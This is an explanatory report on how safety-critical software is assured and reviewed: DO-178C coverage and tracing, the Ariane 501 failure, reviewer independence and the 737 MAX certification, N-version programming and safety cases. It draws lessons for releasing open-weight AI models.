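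Aviation does give credit for finding hidden hardware failures quickly. If a backup part could fail unnoticed and so contribute to a serious accident, the FAA limits its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to 1/1000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. This rule limits how long a hardware fault can persist, but it does not change the assurance level of any software.

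In its rules on risk classes for uncrewed missions, NASA (2024) lists "Ability to Reservice" as one of seven aspects of a mission's complexity, and complexity as one of four considerations in choosing the class. A telescope that astronauts can visit may therefore need less assurance than one they cannot reach. The rules also allow managers to consider whether they could fly the mission again.

The ability to service a spacecraft has little effect on its software class. Flight software is Class B for missions in the three strictest risk classes and Class C for the fourth, so serviceability matters only if it moves a mission into the fourth. The risk classes also mainly concern mission success, since the rules for protecting people are the same in all four. In slides on an earlier version, NASA staff described the differences between classes as more psychological and cultural than quantitative.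 NASA is therefore a rather weak precedent for stricter rules on open weights.

The other industries probably leave repair out of their levels because each level describes a single accident, which is over before anyone can write a patch. They also have other ways to prevent further accidents. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and car makers can recall a faulty model. The standards can therefore focus on how bad one accident would be.

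A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from using it after the first incident, so a level based on one incident would understate the total harm. This matters most for harms in the middle of the scale, because a hazard that could kill thousands would already be at the top level. A model that helps criminals defraud pensioners one at a time might get a low level under these schemes, even though nobody could stop them from using it to defraud a hundred thousand more.

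## What checks must be finished before safety-critical software enters service?

The developer of the most critical aircraft software must show that the code meets every requirement and that every part of it is there for a reason. The developer must also test the code's logic thoroughly and keep enough records to rebuild the exact version that its engineers checked. Standards for industrial plant and spacecraft have similar aims but use somewhat different methods. These checks can still miss a serious fault if the evidence comes from conditions different from those the software will meet, which is how Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

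### From a requirement to the code and back

In an invented example, software controls an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If the spoilers rose at the wrong moment in flight, the aircraft could crash, so their software is level A, the strictest assurance level in DO-178C. The system requirement is that the spoilers extend automatically after landing and never in the air.

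Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement that the program extend the spoilers only if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. They then write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. One might define "spinning" as a wheel speed above 50 knots. A programmer writes the code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the aircraft's computer. Reviewers check each stage against the one before it.

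Testers work from the requirements, because someone who started from the code would tend to accept whatever it did as correct and could not notice a missing feature. They also have to choose test values carefully. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an output that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 would pass even if the programmer had typed 10,000, but tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would reveal the mistake. For the wheels, the testers might use 49, 50 and 51 knots.

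The developer also keeps trace data, which link each requirement to its code and tests. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that these links must work in both directions. The developer can then check that the wheel-speed requirement was implemented and tested, and can also trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains it. If a programmer left in a routine that raises the spoilers for maintenance, and no requirement mentions it, the developer would find it by tracing back from the code. DO-178C calls this extraneous code, and the developer normally has to remove it.

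Some code is not used on a particular aircraft, such as an option for another model. The developer may leave it in if it traces to a requirement and something prevents it from running by accident. Engineers also add requirements that nobody specified at the system level. For example, they might decide to ignore any wheel-speed reading that lasts less than a fifth of a second, because a sensor can give false signals. They must record the reason for each added requirement and send both to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, who may know that even the short delay this causes lengthens the landing run.

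Tracing cannot show that the original requirement was right. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on system requirements written by other engineers, so a developer who follows it faithfully may correctly implement a bad requirement. If the spoilers should also depend on the aircraft's height above the ground, but nobody specified that, all the trace links could be complete and the software would still be dangerous.

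### How much of the code the tests exercise

A set of tests can cover every requirement and still not run all of the code. Engineers therefore record which parts ran during the tests, which is called structural coverage. If some code did not run, they look for the cause, which may be a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that should not be there. They may add a test only if a requirement justifies it.

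DO-178C has three main coverage measures, and the stricter ones apply only at higher levels. Statement coverage means every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage means every decision came out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's result.

In the spoiler example, the decision is "A and (B or C)". A means the pilot has armed the spoilers, B means the landing gear is carrying weight, and C means the wheels are spinning. Three conditions that can each be true (T) or false (F) have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

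| Test (A, B, C) | Situation | Should the spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|
| (T,T,F) | Armed, weight on the gear, wheels not spinning | Yes |
| (F,T,F) | Not armed, weight on the gear, wheels not spinning | No |
| (T,F,F) | Armed, no weight on the gear, wheels not spinning | No |
| (T,F,T) | Armed, no weight on the gear, wheels spinning | Yes |

- **A:** (T,T,F) and (F,T,F) differ only in A, and the result changes.
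- **B:** (T,T,F) and (T,F,F) differ only in B, and the result changes.
- **C:** (T,F,T) and (T,F,F) differ only in C, and the result changes.

Decision coverage would need only the tests (T,T,F) and (F,T,F), since one gives yes and the other no. But if a programmer forgot the wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both tests. The test (T,F,T) exposes the omission, because the spoilers should extend and do not.

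The number of tests MC/DC avoids grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC generally needs a minimum of only n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of roughly 20,000 logic expressions in five level A units from airliners. About 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

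MC/DC still misses some errors. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". This version gives the right answer in all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet it would raise the spoilers whenever the wheels were spinning, even if the pilot had not armed the spoilers. A fifth test, (F,F,T), would find the error. A good tester might include it because the requirement rules out extending unarmed spoilers, but MC/DC coverage is already complete without it.

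The choice of tests also depends on how the programmer writes the rule. "(A and B) or (A and C)" means the same as the original but counts as four conditions, because A appears twice. Under the strictest reading of MC/DC, engineers would have to change one A while holding the other fixed, which is impossible. According to Pothon, the current edition of DO-178C officially allows them to work through the logic instead. The rewritten rule then needs a test in which A is false and C is true, either (F,F,T) or (F,T,T). Neither is among the original four tests, and either would also expose the bracket error.

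In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. It is probably still worth requiring where a wrong decision by the software could destroy an aircraft, provided nobody treats full coverage as proof that the code is correct. MC/DC also depends on programmers having written the important decisions in the code, which is not the case for a neural network.

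At level A, engineers must also account for the compiler, which can add instructions that do not correspond directly to anything the programmer wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement in the source code may cover 75% or less of the resulting machine code. Engineers must identify any instructions they cannot trace to the source and verify them separately.

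### Keeping track of what was checked

Test results are useful only if people know which version of the software was tested. Developers track this through configuration management. They label every version of every item, including the requirements and test records, and fix certain versions as baselines for later changes. They also archive the compiler and other tools. Holloway and Graydon explain that a different compiler version might turn the same source code into slightly different instructions, so the source code alone may not be enough to recreate the software that flew. Controls on loading ensure that only authorised versions reach the aircraft and that someone knows which version each aircraft has.

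Anyone who finds a fault files a problem report so that nobody forgets it. The developer then decides what to change and reviews the result. Holloway and Graydon note that without such controls, every fault would force the developer to repeat each stage of development in full. EASA instead expects a change impact analysis, in which the developer works out what a change affects and which checks to repeat. If the developer raised the wheel-speed threshold from 50 to 60 knots, it would rerun the spoiler tests and examine anything else that used the same value.

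When a developer reuses software from earlier aircraft, EASA expects the developer to review how it performed there and to plan fixes for any reported problem that is still open and could affect safety in the new aircraft.

### Checking the tools

Developers use tools to measure coverage, compare results and sometimes generate code, and a faulty tool could hide faults in the program. A coverage tool, for example, may insert extra instructions to record which parts of the program run. This changes the program, so engineers usually run the same tests with and without them and compare the results. Some tools also skip part or all of a very long decision, so engineers have to know the tool's limits and check the skipped parts by hand.

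A tool needs formal qualification if the developer uses it to replace, reduce or automate a required check and nobody verifies its output. Qualification has five levels, with level 1 the strictest, and the amount of work depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator for level A software needs level 1, because it could put an error directly into the aircraft.

A tool that only looks for errors can at worst miss one, so it normally needs level 5. It needs the stricter level 4 if the developer of level A or B software also uses its result to justify skipping other checks. For example, a tool might show that a calculation can never produce a number too large for the computer to store. If the developer then dropped the tests of what happens when the number is too large, they would depend more on the tool.

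### Formal proof

A test shows how a program behaves with particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input within its assumptions. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use such proofs as certification evidence. Cofer and Miller (2014), in *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, tried three kinds of proof on a common avionics example, a flight guidance system with two channels.

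- **Theorem proving** builds a mathematical argument that the design or code has a certain property.
- **Model checking** searches all the states that a model of the system can reach for one that breaks a rule.
- **Abstract interpretation** calculates limits on the values that variables can take, which can rule out errors such as overflow.

Cofer and Miller showed what evidence each method could produce for DO-178C's verification objectives, but they did not attempt a complete certification. Industry had used formal methods before the supplement existed. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus proved properties of significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

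A proof can be relied on only if its assumptions hold and the tool that produced it is sound. Suppose engineers prove that the spoilers cannot extend in flight, assuming that the wheels never spin in the air. If the wheels do spin, the proof no longer guarantees that the spoilers will stay retracted. Proof tools used for certification generally need to be qualified like any other tool, but NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that they rarely had been before a study of the question in 2014–2016.

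### Industrial plant and spacecraft

DO-178C mainly sets objectives, and developers can propose their own ways of meeting them. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard for industrial safety systems, is more specific about methods. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development, and a technique may be "recommended" at a lower safety integrity level (SIL) and "highly recommended" at a higher one. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision in writing.

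For structural coverage, the two standards become stricter in the same order.

| Full coverage of | DO-178C requires it at | IEC 61508-3 highly recommends it at |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Levels A, B and C | SIL 2 and above |
| Decisions (branches) | Levels A and B | SIL 3 and above |
| Conditions (MC/DC) | Level A | SIL 4 |

Tables of techniques give developers and assessors a clear starting point, but a team can use a recommended technique badly. Objectives leave more room for new methods, but the developer must persuade the regulator that its method works. The two approaches differ partly in emphasis, since DO-178C's coverage rules are also quite specific. Ideas also pass between industries. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) cites the recognition of formal methods in standards such as IEC 61508 as one reason for adding them to aviation's guidance.

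NASA emphasises testing software in conditions like those of the mission, an approach engineers call "test as you fly". Its projects validate flight software on the computer that will run it or in a high-fidelity simulation. Engineers try to reproduce the real sequence of events, including the timing and sensor signals, and introduce faults to see how the software responds. These tests can reveal mistakes that code reviews miss, especially wrong assumptions about the vehicle or its surroundings. Managers then examine the results and any unresolved problems at a readiness review before launch.

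### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, traced the fault to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Ariane 5 had two of these units, one active and one on standby, with the same hardware and software. Their design was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which the software had worked well.

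One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly resume a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

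During the flight, this part of the program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The standby unit shut down, and about a twentieth of a second later the active unit failed for the same reason, so having two units did not help.

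The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore it apart, and its self-destruct system destroyed what remained.

The engineers had considered this type of error and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

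Because the trajectory was not in the specification, nobody tested the unit on it. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals, and Lions concludes that this would have exposed the problem. The project simulated complete flights many times, but with software models in place of the real inertial units. It had planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

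The other checks in this section might not have found the fault. Tracing requirements would have turned up a reason for the alignment function, although that reason applied only to Ariane 4. Tests using Ariane 4's trajectory would have run the faulty conversion, so it would have counted as covered. An attempt to prove the conversion safe should have failed if it assumed nothing about the size of the value, but would have succeeded if it assumed Ariane 4's range. Flight-like testing was the most direct protection, but the project had left out the part that could have exposed the fault.

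### When old evidence still counts

Ariane 501 shows that evidence about software does not transfer to a changed environment without fresh justification. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but relying on them for Ariane 5 required showing that the new rocket would not produce values outside the old one's range.

After a change, engineers can list the assumptions behind the old evidence, check which ones still hold, and repeat only the work that depends on the others. Lions recommended reviewing all the flight software for hidden assumptions and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the programme would use real equipment in its tests wherever possible and simulate real trajectories on the inertial unit's electronics.

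In aviation, a developer who wants credit for software's previous service must show that the earlier use and environment are relevant to the new ones, and a larger claim needs a longer service record, as Pothon explains. EASA's change impact analysis covers changes to the processor, the tools and the software's inputs, even if the program itself stays the same.

Open-weight models make this rule hard to follow, because the developer's test results may no longer apply once someone removes the filters or fine-tunes the model. That person usually has no duty to produce new evidence and may not want any. The developer therefore has to anticipate the most likely changes and test them before publication, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Lions also wanted a mandatory statement of limitations for every mission-critical device. A model developer can publish one with the weights but cannot make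 users stay within those limits.

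## Who must review safety-critical software, and how independent must they be?

The more harm software could do, the more separate its reviewers must be from its developers. A colleague's review may be enough for minor hazards, but some standards require an outside organisation for the worst ones. In aviation, even when software could destroy an airliner, its checkers may work for the same company and manager as its programmers. Company employees also do much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX found that some of these employees knew about serious problems and did not tell the regulator.

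### Three kinds of independence

A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it again when writing the test. Suppose the programmer of the ground spoilers thinks "landed" means only that the landing gear is carrying weight. The code will then pass the test, though both are wrong. A second person may read the requirement differently, and the disagreement exposes the mistake.

But a second person who finds a mistake may keep quiet, for example because the project manager decides who gets promoted. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, therefore distinguishes three kinds of independence.

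- **Technical independence:** the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial independence:** the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's approval.
- **Financial independence:** somebody outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget, so the project can't end an awkward review by cutting its funds.

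A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, a consultant reviewing a flight computer or an AI model may have no prior knowledge of the project but still depend on the developer for the next contract.

### Aircraft

DO-178C requires developers to meet some of its objectives "with independence", which for verification means that someone other than an item's author checks it. Published counts of these objectives disagree. Rapita Systems gives 33 for level A, 21 for B, 8 for C and 5 for D, which is three more at each level than a count from the standard's own tables. The three objectives on dealing with the certification authority, which apply at every level, account for the difference. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* lists the parts of the standard that contain objectives requiring independence, and does not include the part on dealing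 with the certification authority.

| Level | Verification objectives with independence | Quality assurance objectives with independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Some guides give 25 for level A and 14 for level B, but those are totals for the previous edition, DO-178B.

At levels C and D, only quality assurance has to be independent. Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its plans and need the authority to get problems corrected. Programmers at these levels may verify their own code. At level A, someone independent must also check the tests, including whether they cover every requirement.

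According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, the official guidance on DO-178C does not require the reviewer to work for a different company or have a different reporting line. A qualified tool can sometimes replace the second person. The programmer must not write the tests for the low-level requirements but may write those for the high-level ones, because people usually develop these more collaboratively. These rules provide a good deal of technical independence at the top levels but very little of the other two kinds. They should catch many honest mistakes, but they do little to protect a reviewer from a manager's pressure to meet a deadline.

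### Industrial plant, cars and railways

For industrial safety systems, IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the system is safe enough. The standard sets the assessor's minimum independence by safety integrity level.

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person or independent department |
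| SIL 3 | Independent department or independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the company lacks experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new technology. A frontier AI developer would struggle to justify the less strict option.

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has four grades of independence.

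| Grade | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but a different person must do it if it takes place |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from another team who has a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release |

The functional safety assessment needs I3 at ASIL D, I2 at ASIL C and I0 at ASIL B. The 2018 edition requires I3 at every level for the review of the hazard analysis. This is sensible because a team that underrates a hazard also lowers the standard for all its later work, including how independent its other reviewers must be.

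European railway software standards divide the checking among a verifier, a validator and an assessor. The verifier checks each stage of development, the validator judges whether the finished software meets its intended use, and the assessor, who is outside the project, gives a separate judgement on the whole. At the two highest safety integrity levels, the project manager is not allowed to influence the validator's decisions.

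### Checking the finished software again

Britain's nuclear regulator expects two separate bodies of evidence for computer-based safety systems. The first, "production excellence", shows that the supplier developed the software well. The second comes from "independent confidence-building measures", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. For the Sizewell B reactor, this kind of work included analysing the protection system's code mathematically and comparing the compiled program with its source. Even a supplier with an excellent development process needs the second body of evidence, because the independent team may find errors that the supplier's usual methods tend to miss.

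NASA has a permanent Independent Verification and Validation programme, which grew out of recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Its facility in West Virginia dates from 1993. NASA's safety office funds the programme, so a mission's managers cannot cut its budget when they run short of money. The programme's analysts work on the most important missions, starting early in development. They examine whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and how it will respond when something goes wrong.

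This comes close to providing all three kinds of independence. The analysts still belong to the agency that wants the mission to fly, though, and they can advise the people who decide on a launch but cannot veto it.

### Reviews during development, and delegation

Aviation regulators review important software at up to four points before approving it. The first review covers the developer's plans. The second covers the requirements, design and code, and the third covers the tests. These two reviews usually take place when about half of the work they cover is ready. The last review checks the finished product and any open problems. A regulator who objects to the test plan at the first review can save the developer from repeating a year of testing.

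Reviewers sample the work because they cannot read all of it. They might choose ten requirements and follow each one through the code to its test results. EASA requires developers to submit certain documents and provide any other relevant data on request, so it has extensive access but must know what to ask for.

The FAA also delegates many checks to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, act for the FAA but are paid by Boeing. Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress encouraged this delegation. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know their aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and because it lets the FAA spend its limited staff time on the riskiest features. US airline deaths per passenger fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA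 figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee, so delegation did not prevent a large improvement in safety. But the delegates have little managerial or financial independence from the manufacturer.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both fatal crashes a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in October 2018 and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

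The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four matters that Boeing's authorized representatives knew about but apparently did not report.

| Year | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four learned of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
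| 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| 2016 | Faulty sensor data could trigger MCAS, and pilots might struggle if it activated repeatedly | One raised this inside Boeing, where colleagues discounted it, and did not tell the FAA |
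| 2017 | An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | One accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

The first of these should have caused alarm, because FAA guidance assumes a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis for the new version. Its chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The committee found no proof that Boeing had coordinated the redesign with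 the manual request.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, so that requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

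The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, sometimes in harsh language, but a federal audit reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure adequate independence. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

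The audit concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and the House committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. More honest delegates might have helped, but the larger fault was that the system let them decide whether to disclose such a result.

Ending delegation would not have solved everything, since FAA offices also failed to share information with one another. Government reviewers can also come under pressure. In at least one case, on lightning protection for the Boeing 787, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

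### What changed in 2020

The U.S. Congress kept delegation but narrowed it in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The law was enacted on December 27, 2020, and took effect in stages. Several of its provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS.

- **Disclosure:** a manufacturer must give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and of any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. It must also report new information that would materially change what it has submitted.
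- **Manuals:** the pilots' manuals must describe such systems and explain how to respond if they malfunction.
- **Limits on delegation:** for features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the approval work. Routine tasks are exempt.
- **Approval of delegates:** since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit.

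A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is a rather weak deterrent by itself, because Boeing stood to lose at least that much on every aircraft it sold to Southwest. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke a certificate is a much stronger deterrent.

Congress also ordered an expert panel to examine manufacturers with delegated powers. Its 24 members included representatives of pilots' and engineers' unions, NASA staff and employees of other companies. They could enter a manufacturer's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees, and the FAA had to publish any dissenting views with the panel's report. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its delegates but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

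A regulator's own tests also need protection from the influence of the company under review. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests as part of returning the aircraft to service after the crashes.

### When independent people make the same mistakes

Reviewers with complete information and no conflict of interest can still miss the same faults the developer missed. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

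*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

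Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs if the failures were independent. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson calculated that this was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected from independent failures, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

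Some pairs of programs were much worse than average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California failed 936 times. By chance, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times, even though their programmers studied on opposite sides of the country.

Many of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Experience did not prevent such mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

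The experiment used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper does not claim that extra versions are useless. If three programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs failed together ten times as often as chance predicts, the majority would be wrong on about 30 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for one program alone and about 3 if the failures were independent.

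The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have lowered the cost of writing programs. Ten versions from one model could easily be based on the same misunderstanding, so a developer should measure how often they fail together before relying on a vote among them.

Reviewers probably have the same problem, although Knight and Leveson did not test them. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of those faults will escape both. If they find the same faults difficult, as many as 10% could escape both, in which case the second reviewer would add nothing. Hiring the second reviewer from another company helps reduce pressure from managers, but two companies may employ people with the same training who run the same tests. The British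 nuclear regulator has good reason for preferring different methods, because a second reviewer who uses them is more likely to find what the first missed.

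## What written evidence is required, and what is a safety case?

Regulators ask developers for written evidence in two main ways. In the prescriptive tradition, a standard lists what the developer has to document, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. In the goal-based tradition, which is common in British defence, rail and nuclear work, the developer has to write a safety case, which is its own argument that the system is safe, together with the supporting evidence. Researchers and some AI companies have taken up the idea, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot use most of the arguments available for a closed model. Its safety case depends mainly on showing that the model could not do serious harm even after someone has removed the safeguards.

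### The documents behind an airliner's software

At the start of a project, the developer of aircraft software writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. It describes the software, proposes an assurance level and explains how the developer will comply with the rules. Reviewers using the *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification Document Review Checklist* (2023) also check whether the plan summarises the reasons for the proposed level and covers matters such as redundancy and fault tolerance. At the end, the developer writes a Software Accomplishment Summary to show that the plan was carried out. A typical template, StrictDoc's *Software Accomplishment Summary*, has sections for the software's change history, its current status and a statement of compliance.

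A developer submits at least these two documents and a configuration index, which identifies the exact version of the software, according to eInfochips' *Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items*. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains that the developer keeps the test results, trace data and other records for the regulator to request.

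DO-178C is only loosely prescriptive. Developers can choose their methods, but not the objectives or what counts as adequate safety. This makes review easier, because a missing document is obvious and reviewers have seen the same kinds of documents on earlier projects. But a developer can file every required document without explaining why they show that this particular aircraft is safe.

### What a safety case contains

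Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). The European railway standard EN 50129 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 both require a safety case (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The definition also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Holloway and Graydon leave those adjectives out because a safety case can be bad, and someone has to evaluate it before calling it compelling.

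Hawkins uses the example of a pump that gives patients insulin.

- **Claim:** the statement that the developer wants to support, here that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- **Context:** the information that fixes what the claim means. The design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced the risk from each hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.
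- **Argument:** the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The pump has three hazards, which are blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. If the developer has dealt adequately with each one, the pump is adequately safe.
- **Evidence:** the facts at the bottom of the argument, such as test results showing how accurately the pump delivers a dose.

The developer divides each claim into smaller ones until the evidence supports them directly. A case also contains assumptions, which the developer states but does not argue for. In this example, an important assumption would be that the list of three hazards is complete.

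The protections a system needs depend on where it is used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that the same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home, where it touches frail people, and in a factory, where it mainly endangers maintenance staff. ISO 26262 allows engineers to assess a component before they know where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. For example, an electric car might have one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and engineers who do not know which must analyse every arrangement. An open-weight model poses the same problem, with far more possible uses than a motor.

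The British Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* goes further by calling for a case that shows both that an aircraft is safe to operate and that its operators are operating it safely. A model developer could not show that copies it cannot observe are being used safely.

### The argument hidden in DO-178C

NASA's Explicate '78 project, carried out for the FAA, showed that the two traditions are more alike than they seem. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the safety case that is implicit in DO-178C. For level D, the least strict level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It is supported by the claims that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect the requirements for the whole system and that the finished program meets those high-level requirements.

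Both claims are about correctness, while the top claim is about safety. The top claim follows from them only on the assumption that other engineers have made the system requirements safe. Holloway and Graydon suggest that some critics of the standard have missed this assumption because it is often hard to see in the text.

They also separated the main argument from a "confidence argument", which contains the reasons to trust the evidence. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance belong there. All the differences between levels B and A were in the confidence argument. Level A requires the developer to give better reasons for believing that the software is correct, but it adds no claims about how the software behaves.

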